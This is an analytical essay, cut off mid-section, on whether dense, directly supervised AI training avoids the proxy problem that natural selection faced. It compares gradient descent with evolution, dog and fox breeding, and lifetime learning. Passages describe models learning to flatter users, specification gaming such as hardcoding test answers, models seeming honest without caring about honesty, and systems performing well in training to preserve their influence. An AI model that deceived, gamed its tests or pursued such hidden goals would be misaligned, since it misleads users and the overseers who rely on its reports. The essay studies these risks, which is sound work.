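# Does dense, directly supervised AI training escape the proxy problem that natural selection faced?

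## The proxy problem and the claim that AI training avoids it

The proxy problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is the concern that a system trained towards one goal will come to pursue a different one that was correlated with the first during training. The usual precedent is natural selection, which favoured organisms that left descendants but produced animals that mostly want food, warmth, mates and company. Some writers expect AI training to fail in the same way. Others think the precedent is a poor one because developers have means of control that natural selection lacked.

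A squirrel that hides nuts while food is plentiful is more likely to survive the winter and mate in spring. Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts therefore left more offspring, and over many generations the urge became innate. The squirrels didn't need to know anything about winter or genes. To store food as part of a plan to have descendants, a squirrel would need a brain that understands winter, eating, mating and how they are connected. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters before they had such a brain. The urge is also inefficient. In the few studies that the supplement mentions, squirrels lost 70 percent or more of the nuts they hid, apparently mostly because they forgot where the nuts were.

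The urge to hoard is a proxy, meaning something that correlated with the target and that the animal pursues instead. Humans have many proxies, and the taste for sugar shows how one can go wrong. Among our ancestors, sweetness correlated with calories and calories with survival, so people who liked sweet things did well. People later learned to make sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one after a "technological upgrade". Before the upgrade, an observer would have had trouble seeing any difference.

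### How a language model learns

These AI systems are mostly large language models, which read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A model's output depends on its input and its parameters, which are numbers that start out random. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Bouchard explains in *How LLMs Learn* that training means repeatedly predicting a hidden next token, measuring the error, and adjusting the parameters by gradient descent.

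A small case shows what the adjustment involves. Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris", to which the network gives a probability of 20 percent. A common measure of error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. Gradient descent computes, for every parameter, how a small change in it would alter the loss, and then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

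new *w* = *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *w* is a parameter, *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter, and η is a small number that sets the step size. After one step the network might give "Paris" 21 percent, for a loss of about 1.56. The procedure then repeats billions of times on other text. Nobody decides what a given parameter should stand for. Developers often choose the loss for convenience. Gradient descent requires a quantity that changes smoothly, and Manning's *How does GPT Learn?* notes that a direct objective such as accuracy does not, so developers use a substitute.

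Doing this over a large body of text is pretraining. Post-training then moves the model towards the behaviour that developers want. Part of it uses examples of good answers, which again supply target tokens. In another part, the model produces an answer, a grader gives it a score, called the reward, and gradient descent makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests on code, or another model. "Training signal" here means whatever training uses to change the system, including both target tokens and rewards. The counterpart in natural selection is differences in reproduction.

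### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, respectively co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the best-known proponents of the view that AI training will have the same result as natural selection. They make the case in Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Their argument is roughly as follows.

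1. Developers grow AI systems and do not design them. They set up the network and choose the data, gradient descent finds the parameters, and nobody understands the mechanisms that result.
2. Gradient descent resembles selection in keeping whatever mechanism most easily improves measured performance, even if that builds in a drive that nobody wanted.
3. Measured performance is consistent with many goals. In the authors' own example, the training data do not distinguish "do what's genuinely helpful" from "do what makes the human say you're being helpful".
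4. Goals that coincide in training come apart once the system has options that training did not contain, as sweetness and nutrition came apart for humans.
5. Very few of the goals that could emerge in this way would leave people alive and well if something far more capable than people pursued them.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone built a superintelligent AI by such methods, it would pursue something that looks pointless to humans, and that human extinction would be a side effect.

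The goals they have in mind need not be neat. In an earlier essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) wrote that he expects trained minds to care about "correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways". He compared this to people liking ice cream frozen but not melted, a detail that no one could have worked out from knowing that selection favours reproduction.

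The biology supports only part of this argument. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the core of the book as the claim that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind does little to help us predict what it will want in other circumstances. Sugar, sucralose and contraception are fair evidence for that. Concluding that a system will want something fatal requires the further premise that acceptable goals are very rare. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents this premise as a separate claim, that the set of drives compatible with human flourishing is vanishingly narrow. Evolution provides little evidence for or against it. A reader could accept all the biological evidence and still think that a goal close to the intended one would be close enough.

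### The reply

Those who reject the comparison accept that humans ended up with proxies, but they say this had particular causes that AI training lacks. Quintin Pope is a main proponent of this view. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues against using human evolution to forecast the growth of AI capabilities, in part because whatever animals learn within their lifetimes is lost with each generation. Zack M. Davis (2024) gives a particularly full statement of the reply as it applies to goals in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir.

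Simplicia attributes the human case to sparse feedback. The only information selection carried about which gene variants were good was how common each one was, so any drive that was easy to build and happened to work would do. AI developers, she argues, can supply as much feedback as they like. They are looking for a program that reproduces billions of specific outputs from specific inputs, and a crude urge that gets one overall result right will not do that. She also says that post-training strengthens courses of action that earned reward, often with a penalty for straying far from what the pretrained model would have written, rather than searching all possible programs for the one that wins the most approval.

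Developers' other tools strengthen the reply. They can state what they want in words. Pretraining gives the network human concepts before anyone trains it towards a goal, so a concept of helpfulness may already be there for training to pick out, whereas squirrels never had a concept of descendants for selection to use. Developers can also look inside a network, test it, and retrain it before release. If each of these removes one cause of the human outcome, then that outcome is very weak evidence about AI.

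Simplicia also argues that selection did better than people suppose. We say that farmers breed cows for milk, not for "fitness". By the same standard, selection bred humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease, and humans do want things much like these. The puzzle then comes from using one abstract word, "fitness", to sum up many pressures. This seems right, but it should only partly reassure developers, since they too can be wrong about which behaviour their training favours.

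In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly and can learn far more from a thousand batches of tokens than natural selection encodes in genes over a thousand generations. But they think this makes things worse in one respect. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to lying, so making people really care about honesty was a compact way to make them seem honest. A network can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so training can make it seem honest without making it care about honesty.

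That is a serious point, but it weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument. The more gradient descent differs from natural selection, the less the human case can show about how AI training would fail. Their fallback is that any method of growing a superintelligence will probably run into complications, including methods with no parallel in biology. That is a claim about training in general, and it needs support from evidence from AI systems. Good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence against it because, as Doomimir observes, humans in their ancestral environment would also have looked as though they were doing a good job of maximising fitness.

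### Two gaps

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two ways training can miss its goal. Suppose developers want an assistant to give users accurate advice, and users grade it by pressing a thumbs-up button when an answer pleases them. Suppose also that the accurate answer pleases the user on 90 of every 100 questions and disappoints on the other 10, where the user would rather hear something false.

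The intended goal is what the developers want the system to pursue, including in situations that training did not cover. Here, that goal is accuracy on all 100 questions, but the training signal favours pleasing answers on all 100. The two differ on 10 questions. This difference is the outer gap, and finding a signal that matches the intended goal is what researchers call the outer alignment problem. Now suppose the network learns to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed, because that usually earned a thumbs-up. A user who wants harsh criticism of a draft essay will get agreement and be annoyed. The difference between what the signal favours (pleasing) and what the system learned (agreeing) is the inner gap, and closing it is the inner alignment problem.

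It would be natural to think that both gaps should be as small as possible, but this is not quite right. Compare a system that has learned exactly what the signal favours with one that has learned to be accurate. The pleaser has no inner gap. It collects 100 thumbs-up and gives 10 users false answers. The accurate system collects 90, so by the standard of the signal it has failed to learn its lesson, and it is the system that the developers wanted. What matters is the distance from the intended goal to the learned goal. If *d* stands for distance, then

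*d*(intended, learned) ≤ *d*(intended, signal) + *d*(signal, learned)

and the sum on the right is only a ceiling, because an inner gap can cancel an outer one. (The formula is a picture. Nobody has an agreed way to measure the distance between goals.)

Which of the two systems training produces depends partly on which questions it includes. If the 10 awkward questions appear in training, each one teaches the system to please, and a more efficient training method will teach this more efficiently. If only the other 90 appear, the two systems earn identical scores, so the training signal can't favor either one. The outcome then depends on other things, such as which goal gradient descent can more easily build from what the network already contains.

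The distinction also changes how to read the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite language models' tendency to flatter users, even those at risk of psychosis, as a modern version of the squirrel's urge, but they also say that training often reinforced flattery. To that extent, the models learned what the signal favoured, and the fault was an outer gap. Natural selection had no outer gap because nobody intended anything by it, so its failure to produce creatures that want descendants was an inner gap alone. Developers may well have an advantage over selection in getting a system to learn what the signal favours, but they also have to make the signal favour the right thing, which selection never had to do.

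### Turner's objection

All of this assumes that the training signal contains a goal for the system to learn. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, disputed that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward changes the network, and that it is a mistake to read it as a statement of what is good or to expect the trained system to want it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts litter in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active in the robot's network as it tidies, which concern litter and bins. Even if the robot later found out that the button controls its training, it would have no motive to seize the button, because no press ever strengthened a computation aimed at getting the button pressed.

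Turner himself uses evolution to argue that selecting systems for high reward need not yield systems that want reward. Selection for inclusive fitness (an organism's genetic contribution to later generations through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through its effect on relatives' offspring) did not produce animals that want inclusive fitness. Selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot's target is the only red object in its surroundings, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the target. The same fact alarms Yudkowsky and Soares, but Turner is more hopeful about it because one of the things that accompanies reward may be the task the developers wanted done.

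Turner has since given up one of his supporting arguments, which was that a system early in training would not know about reward and so would have no thoughts about it for training to strengthen. Language models have already read about reward by the end of pretraining. He now considers the direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training with rewards will not produce it spontaneously. He also distinguishes it from what he calls specification gaming, such as hardcoding the answers to a set of tests instead of writing the program. In his view, specification gaming accounts for nearly all the "reward hacking" seen so far, and it requires no desire for reward.

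His central point still holds after the correction, and it affects how to use the two gaps. "What the training signal favours" has to mean the behaviour that training strengthens, with no assumption that the reward contains a hidden wish. An inner gap is also not in itself a defect, because a system that cared only about its reward would have no such gap but would still be a bad thing to build.

We should therefore ask which gap each of the developers' advantages narrows, and whether it brings the learned goal closer to the intended one. Feedback on every token may tie a network closely to its targets without improving a bad target. An instruction in words may express the intention far better than any score, but the network may still learn something else from it.

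## What natural selection could measure and what it could change

AI developers' advantages over natural selection matter only if their absence explains why selection never produced people whose main aim is inclusive fitness. Selection responds only to how many copies of a gene variant reach the next generation. It changes only how common each variant is, so it can shape an animal's goals only through those changes.

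### One generation

Suppose 1 percent of an early human population carries a genetic variant that makes sweet food slightly more pleasant, and carriers leave on average 1 percent more offspring than everyone else. One generation then runs as follows.

1. Parents conceive children whose genomes differ. Each child gets a shuffled half of each parent's genes, plus some new mutations.
2. The children's brains grow under rules that the genes set, and then learn for decades. A carrier learns where the ripe fruit is and which cousin will share it.
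3. Some of them raise more children than others. The variant contributes a little to this, and so do drought, infection, luck in hunting and thousands of other genes.
4. The variant's share of the population rises from 1 percent to about 1.01 percent.
5. The generation dies. What its members learned disappears with them, except for what they taught others or left behind.

At this pace the variant needs about 920 generations to go from 1 percent to 99 percent, which is more than 18,000 years at 20 years per generation. This estimate leaves out the effect of chance. A new mutation with the same advantage starts in one individual and has only about a 2 percent chance of ever becoming common, because its first few carriers can easily die childless for reasons unrelated to the mutation.

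The number of surviving children also does not show why anyone had them. Suppose one woman feeds her children because she loves them, and another feeds hers as part of a plan to have descendants. If the same number of children survive, selection does not distinguish between the two women. It can favour one motive over the other only when they lead to different numbers of descendants.

Biologists and AI writers dispute the last step. Pope says that everything each generation of animals learns is lost, with human culture as the exception. Jan Kulveit replies in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* that this is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass on a good deal without genes. Parents teach, the young imitate, mothers' hormones affect the unborn, and beavers leave dams to their descendants. Kulveit also points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey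 performs an action and when it watches another monkey do the same. They make up about 10 percent of the neurons in some regions of the monkey cortex, and he thinks they could support a lot of imitation.

Kulveit seems right that "lost" should read "mostly lost". The correction matters less for goals than for skills, because these channels carry habits and techniques but do not particularly favour a wish for descendants. A culture can even spread a way of life that lowers its followers' fertility, as monastic orders do, if it keeps recruiting.

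### How much information selection can add

Several biologists have tried to calculate how much information selection can add to a genome in one generation. They measure it in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that the same result would arise by chance. DNA has four bases, so selection adds log₂ 4 = 2 bits when it determines which base occupies a site.

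Selection pays for this in deaths and childlessness. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, expressed the price as the substitutional load, *L*ₑ, which is the fitness a population gives up while a better variant replaces a worse one. He found that the rate of gain is proportional to it:

*H* = *L*ₑ / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 *L*ₑ bits per generation

With his estimate of 0.199 for the load, *H* is about 0.29 bits. He estimated that a total of about 100 million bits had been gained in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, which implies an average generation of about a year and a half. He based his estimate of the load on the hypothesis that evolution tends to keep the total load as small as possible, so the figure of 0.29 is uncertain.

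Robert Worden reached a similar conclusion in a 1995 paper. His 2022 postscript to it, *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, repeats the main result, that the rate is "typically a small fraction of a bit per generation".

Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) is where readers of the AI debate are most likely to have met this limit. If two parents have 16 children and only 2 breed, selection cuts 16 possibilities to 2, which gives 3 bits of information. Yudkowsky took 1 bit as a rough figure for mammals. LessWrong's summary of the argument notes that Worden's limit applies to the species as a whole, not to each couple, so all the useful variants in the gene pool share that one bit.

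Yudkowsky then reasoned that, because copying errors occur at about one per 100 million bases per generation, one bit of selection could protect only about 100 million bases from decay. That would cap the meaningful part of the human genome at 25 megabytes. But when he simulated a sexually reproducing population, the result did not match the calculation. A second program, by Wei Dai, suggested that the whole genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note advising readers not to cite the calculation.

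Recombination, the shuffling of parents' genes in sexual reproduction, is a large part of what such limits leave out. Suppose one individual has a mutation that gives it 50 percent more offspring, and another has one that gives it 1 percent more. If offspring are copies of a single parent, the first individual's descendants displace the second's, and the smaller improvement is lost. With recombination, some descendants inherit both mutations, and selection can promote the two together. David MacKay's textbook chapter "Why have sex?" compares the two kinds of reproduction. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) lists it among later work showing that gains can exceed the early limits. In the paper's simulations of 10,000 genetic sites, populations without recombination kept less information for the same amount of selection.

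Hledík and colleagues also proved a general bound:

information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 where selection acts on both parents. *C* is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally the organisms reproduce:

*C* = Σ *x* × *w* × log₂ *w*

The sum runs over all genotypes in the population, *x* is the share of organisms with a given genotype, and *w* is their expected number of offspring relative to the average.

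Suppose that half the population leaves 20 percent more offspring than average and the other half 20 percent fewer. Then

*C* = (0.5 × 1.2 × log₂ 1.2) + (0.5 × 0.8 × log₂ 0.8) ≈ 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029

Hledík and colleagues use nearly the same cost, 0.03, with an effective population of 10,000 and two parents. This gives a bound of 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. With the same values, the earlier theories would give a bound of about 0.03 bits.

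The difference is so large because the earlier theories assumed strong selection, which is wasteful. A variant present in one individual out of 10,000 would take over the population by chance alone with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so making its success certain adds log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. The quickest method is to let only that individual reproduce, which has a cost of 13.3, so selection gains one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection acting on many variants at once can achieve up to *N* bits per unit of cost, because more of the inequality in reproduction affects whether a variant ends up common rather than how fast it spreads.

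At the upper limit of 600 bits per generation, selection could have specified a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, but Hledík and colleagues think this unlikely. Some selection was probably strong, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. Still, with figures ranging from 0.29 to 600, "one bit per generation" is not a safe premise for an argument about AI. Even 600 bits per generation has to cover livers, bones and immune systems as well as motives. It is also small compared with the volume of text that trains a language model, though how much of that text bears on the model's goals is a separate question.

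### What a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. At 2 bits each, they could hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The genome probably contains far less information than that. Hledík and colleagues report that less than 15 percent of it is under detectable selection, which is at most about 110 megabytes, and many of those sequences could change without affecting their function. The rest may also hold some information, spread thinly over many sites.

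A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. Even if the whole genome described only the brain, it would hold less than a tenth of a bit per neuron. The genome therefore has to reuse the same instructions to build many parts instead of storing a wiring diagram, and learning has to supply the detail.

A further obstacle is that a person's genes are fixed at conception, before that person has learned a language, their mother's face or what winter is. An adult belief such as "my sister's children will go hungry if the harvest fails" depends on connections that learning formed. These differ from one brain to another, so the belief has no fixed location where a gene could act to strengthen it.

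Genes can link things that an untaught nervous system can detect, such as sweetness, warmth and pain, to circuits that reinforce or discourage whatever behavior led to them. They can also set rules for development, such as when puberty begins and how readily neural connections change at different ages. Adult goals then develop from experience.

Genes still have considerable influence. Squirrels hoard nuts without being taught, and sexual desire and attachment to infants appear in every human society. Selection can evidently build specific motives where a reliable cue exists. Inclusive fitness offers no such cue, because it has no taste or smell and much of the result arrives decades after the behaviour that produced it, often after the person has died.

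### Pope's two-level account

Pope uses these points to explain why people's values have so little to do with fitness. Selection is an outer process that sets up a brain's initial structure and reward circuits. The brain then learns with its own objective, which doesn't include fitness. The objective is to predict its sensory input and to get what its reward circuits respond to.

Learning within a lifetime is also much faster than selection. Pope cautiously assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. He adds that if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned survived as culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than the genes. Selection also doesn't intervene during a lifetime, so it doesn't correct a child who develops a taste for something useless.

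To repeat this arrangement, Pope argues, an AI developer would have to build a learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process had, and let it run unsupervised. The developer could choose the network's layout and reward function but could not intervene again until training had finished. Developers of language models instead use gradient descent to change the parameters of the same network that will later do the work.

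The figure of 1.2 billion is crude because it counts steps without measuring what each step achieves, and nobody knows what a single "update" to a brain amounts to. This probably doesn't matter much, since the conclusion would hold even if the figure were off by a factor of a thousand. A more serious limitation is that the figure can indicate how much lifetime learning can change a person, but not in what direction. If human reward circuits had tracked fitness closely, a billion updates guided by them would have produced people who wanted something close to fitness. So much of the reason people want other things must be what those circuits reward.

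Pope also uses the two levels to reject the usual reading of examples such as artificial sweeteners, which is that selection trained humans in one environment and they now operate in another. Pope argues that each person learns afresh from birth, so ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs that turn out differently because their data differ. This is right about learned tastes but less convincing about the reward circuits beneath them, which selection shaped in a world without sucralose and which respond to sucralose anyway. The example still shows a mechanism persisting after the conditions that made it useful have changed, although that mechanism is a reward circuit and not an adult goal.

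Kulveit accepts that the relation between selection and brains is a reasonably good model of one optimising process creating another, but observes that selection kept brains mostly in line with fitness in every species except ours. Other animals' brains also learn throughout life, so on this view two levels of optimisation can't explain the human case alone, and the rise of culture must be part of the explanation. One could reply that other animals pursue proxies too but have never invented anything like contraception. In either case, the two levels seem to create the possibility of a gap between what brains pursue and fitness, and new options determine how wide it becomes.

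### Separating the causes

Writers on both sides often conflate several explanations of why natural selection did not produce a goal of maximizing fitness, even though these explanations have different implications for AI.

Natural selection gets one result per lifetime and spreads it over the whole genome. This lack of information helps explain why many drives are crude, but it can't be the full explanation. The genome had room for elaborate motives concerning sex, rank and infants, and it isn't obvious that a desire for descendants would take up more space. More information of the same kind also wouldn't have distinguished between motives that lead to the same number of children.

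The core of Pope's account is that selection controls goals indirectly. Selection changes genes, genes affect how a brain develops, and the brain then learns its goals. A small genetic change may have no predictable effect on a particular adult goal, even when a small change to that goal would have been useful.

Natural selection can only strengthen something that already exists in some form. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, a technical idea from twentieth-century biology, so they had no desire for it that selection could strengthen. By the time people had the concept, their reward circuits had long since formed around other things.

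Predicting how a choice will affect one's number of descendants takes time and energy, and the answer is often wrong. A dragonfly could not carry a brain capable of trying. Even a human who calculated whether each friendship would lead to more grandchildren might well have had fewer descendants than one who simply liked company. On this explanation, proxies such as liking company were the best design available within these limits.

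*Reuse of older drives.* Hunger, fear and sexual desire are far older than human planning. When planning evolved, it served these drives, which already controlled behavior. Replacing them all with a single aim would have required many intermediate stages, and selection eliminates stages that work badly, even if they might eventually lead to something better.

Like an evolved organism, an AI system has a limited amount of computation to spend on each decision. Gradient descent, like natural selection, makes small changes to what already exists. More feedback alone would not remove either limit.

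### The grandchildren objection

The human concept of grandchildren is an awkward counterexample to the missing-concept explanation, which appeals to optimists about AI because language models do have concepts of the things developers want. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, but they knew what grandchildren were, and could count them and see whether they were thriving. The number of surviving grandchildren is also a far better proxy for fitness than comfort or status. If a relevant concept were all that selection needed to instill a goal, having surviving grandchildren should have become people's main aim in life.

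Natural selection did not make people want as many descendants as possible. Most people like the thought of having some grandchildren, but few would prefer a hundred to three. On an ordinary day, the wish to rest, eat or impress somebody affects what a person does much more than the wish for grandchildren. Training might likewise leave an AI system with a good concept of the intended goal but stronger motives that have little to do with it.

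Defenders of the explanation reply that having a concept is only one of several conditions that selection needed. People also had to want grandchildren at least sometimes, make plans on that basis, and carry them out. Those plans had to produce more descendants than ordinary drives did, and genetic variation had to make some people more inclined to all of this than others. Inclusive fitness failed the first condition because nobody could think of it. The desire for grandchildren may have failed a later one. Most people who lived to see grandchildren had already made the decisions that affected how many they would have, so they had little chance to learn which plans worked. And if genes can't target a learned concept in the brain, there may have been no variation that increased the desire for grandchildren without disturbing much else. Selection may also have partly instilled this desire,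 since many people do want grandchildren.

This reply makes the explanation consistent with the facts but also weakens it. If having a concept does not lead selection to turn it into a goal, the missing concept cannot explain the human outcome alone. Indirect control and the demands of planning must explain much of it. For AI, finding a concept of helpfulness in a network would show that one condition for making helpfulness a goal is met, but not whether the others are. The path from a parameter to a concept is much shorter than the path from a gene to one, which should help. But gradient descent will still make some changes more easily than others, and the desired change may not be among the easy ones.

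### Whether selection had a target to miss

Some critics reject the whole exercise, arguing that selection has no goal. It is a name for what happens when heritable variants reproduce at different rates. It favours thick fur in a cold climate and thin fur when the climate warms, and a behaviour that helps in one century can be a handicap in the next. On this view, "fitness" is a label for a long series of unrelated pressures, so there was never a target for humans to miss.

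A related objection is that if the test is spreading one's genes, humans have passed it better than any other recent species. In the discussion below Kulveit's essay, one commenter compares about 8 billion humans with 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees.

The usual answer to the first objection is that gradient descent has no goals either and just reduces a number. The comparison requires only a criterion that decides which changes persist, and "leaves more descendants" is such a criterion even though the traits that satisfy it vary with the climate. Similarly, a program learning to play Go has to change its tactics as its opponents improve, but the rule for winning stays the same. We can then ask whether a process that keeps changes by some criterion will produce a mind that cares about that criterion, which natural selection mostly didn't do in humans.

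Population figures do not change this, because they measure how well human genes have spread, not what people want. That genetic success may not last, since fertility in many industrialised countries is already too low to keep their populations stable.

The critics argue more convincingly against a stronger claim, that the human case shows how *far* a trained system will stray. As Simplicia's remark about breeding cows for milk implies, the size of the miss depends on how one describes the target, and biology offers no way to choose between the descriptions. Developers do have an intended goal, so it makes sense to ask how far a system's learned goal is from it, but the human case can't be used to estimate that distance. It can show that such gaps occur and suggest what causes them. The table lists each cause with the feature of AI training that would remove it.

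| Cause of the missing fitness goal | AI advantage that would remove it | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information: one reproductive result per lifetime, spread over the whole genome | Feedback on every token | Plentiful feedback may still fit several goals equally well |
| Indirect control: selection changes genes, and the brain then learns its own goals | Gradient descent adjusts the network that will act | Some changes to a network are easier to make than others |
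| No concept of fitness for selection to strengthen | Human concepts learned from text before training towards a goal | A system can have a concept without pursuing it, as with grandchildren |
| Cost of long-range planning | Goals stated in words, and more computation for each decision | Computation is still limited, so short cuts may still pay |
| Reuse of older machinery | Inspection, and retraining from an earlier stage or from scratch | Gradient descent also builds on what is already there |

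## Selective breeding and learning within a lifetime

AI training gives denser feedback than natural selection does, and people choose that feedback for a purpose. Arguments about evolution often treat these two differences as one. Biology has cases with one feature but not the other, so we can examine their effects separately.

| | Nobody chose the criterion for a purpose | Somebody chose the criterion |
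|---|---|---|
| **Sparse feedback** | Natural selection: how many descendants an organism leaves | Selective breeding: which animals the breeder allows to mate |
| **Dense feedback** | Learning within a lifetime: reward circuits fixed by the genes | AI training: target tokens and rewards picked by developers (often dense, though some rewards come only at the end of a long task) |

A breeder decides roughly once per animal whether it will have offspring. Like natural selection, this decision affects behaviour only indirectly, through genes. A child gets feedback all day, but much of it comes from brain circuits that nobody designed and no parent can rewrite.

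### Breeding for friendliness

In 2026, some critics of comparing AI training to natural selection proposed dog breeding as a better comparison. Developers choose a model's pretraining text and its later tasks and graders, much as breeders decide how dogs live and which of them mate. People wanted animals that behave well around people, so on this view dogs should be judged by that standard, not by whether they pursue inclusive fitness. By that standard, dogs turned out fairly well. They have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. Seeing a human face raises their oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. The breeds that attack people unprompted are mostly ones that people bred for aggression.

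The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already made a version of this argument about people in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls natural selection a "relatively weak analogy" for AI training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction, would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of behaviour that humans now show. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he finds it plausible that it would break down only far beyond current human abilities.

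This is an intuition about an experiment that nobody has run, and Christiano says he gives most of the points on his list without argument. He still expects a breakdown at some level. Elsewhere in the post he gives a possible reason, which is that past some level of capability, a very wide range of motives would lead a system to perform well in training because doing so preserves its influence. Unlike dogs, the people in Christiano's programme would know they were being bred, and some could act friendly in order to have children.

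The dog comparison has a similar limit. Dogs are safe companions partly because their intelligence is limited. A superintelligence with a dog's psychology might prefer a world of ideal owners, more devoted than any human, to one containing the humans who bred it.

Pessimists also reply that selection controls only what it tests. Tigers are orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so a gazelle that judged a tiger's colour by sight would be wrong. Breeders who wanted flat-faced pugs and bulldogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe. The pug is the better example, since people chose the criterion and could see the animals. But breeders could also hear the dogs wheezing and kept breeding them, so the problem came at least partly from what they chose to reward.

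### The Siberian foxes

Domesticating dogs took thousands of years, and nobody kept records. Both optimists and pessimists can look to a controlled experiment that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in Novosibirsk in 1959, with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment with him and later led it, writes in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that Belyaev thought tamability mattered more than any other quality in determining how well an animal would adapt to life among people.

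Scientific American's *Man's new best friend?* describes how cubs were selected for breeding. Every month, starting when a cub was one month old, an experimenter offered it food while trying to pet and handle it. At seven or eight months, each cub got an overall tameness score based on whether it approached a person standing at its pen and whether it tried to bite when touched. Fewer than 20 percent of each generation bred. *Human Social Evolution* puts the share at about 10 percent.

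The experimenters called foxes "elite" if they sought out people, whimpered for attention and licked their handlers. Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, a first-person account from the experiment, says that 2 percent of the sixth generation were elite. The share was 18 percent by the tenth generation, according to the University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project*. It reached about 35 percent by the twentieth and 70 to 80 percent by the thirtieth.

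Upbringing could explain some of this, because a calm mother may raise calm cubs. To test this, the experimenters moved embryos between tame and aggressive females, and the cubs took after their genetic mothers. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* compared the tame line with a second line that the experimenters bred for aggression, and found significant differences in variant frequency at 68 of 48,294 variable sites in the genome. A 2025 scientific opinion, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, summarises a comparison of tame foxes with ordinary Finnish farm foxes. The tame foxes had less cortisol in their blood both before and after handlers caught and restrained them, and crosses between the two kinds had intermediate levels. The groups were small, with 8 to 19 animals in each.

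The main criticism of the popular story, in which ten generations of selection turned wild animals into pets, is that the founding foxes were already farm-bred. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the 1880s. Farmers there had reason to keep docile animals, because experts at the time linked docility to better breeding, and old photographs show people holding foxes in their arms. Belyaev started with exceptionally calm foxes from this stock, so his selection probably worked mostly on variants that the population already contained. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few would breed in captivity and the experiment ended.

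Lord and colleagues also doubt that selecting foxes for tameness brought floppy ears, curled tails and white patches with it. White patches appeared in 12 percent of the selected foxes and 1 percent of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 percent and 1 percent. Cubs whose ears stood up late were rare in both groups, at 0.23 and 0.17 percent. Several of these traits existed on the Canadian farms before anybody selected for tameness, and in populations this small, chance alone can produce large differences. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) accepts that domesticated animals share such traits but attributes them to changes in reproduction.

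These criticisms don't overturn the result for tameness. They also weaken the experiment as evidence for the pessimistic view that strong selection for one trait brings unintended traits with it. But they suggest that breeding worked quickly because breeders could select from foxes that were already friendly. A pretrained language model may be more like a farm fox than an otter, since it can already produce friendly text before post-training.

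The fox experiment provides less evidence about goals. The test measured how a fox responded to a person at its pen, and selection produced foxes that respond warmly in that situation. Neither the test nor the breeding required a fox to want anything *for* that person, so the experiment doesn't show whether the foxes do.

### Choosing hens or choosing cages

Belyaev's criterion was close to what he wanted. In one case, breeders trying to increase egg production chose a criterion that seemed just as direct, but it backfired.

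Commercial hens often live several to a cage. Trying to increase egg production by breeding from the hens that lay the most favours aggression, because a hen that pecks her cage-mates and keeps them from the feed can lay more herself while the cage as a whole lays less. Farmers have commonly trimmed hens' beaks to limit injuries from pecking.

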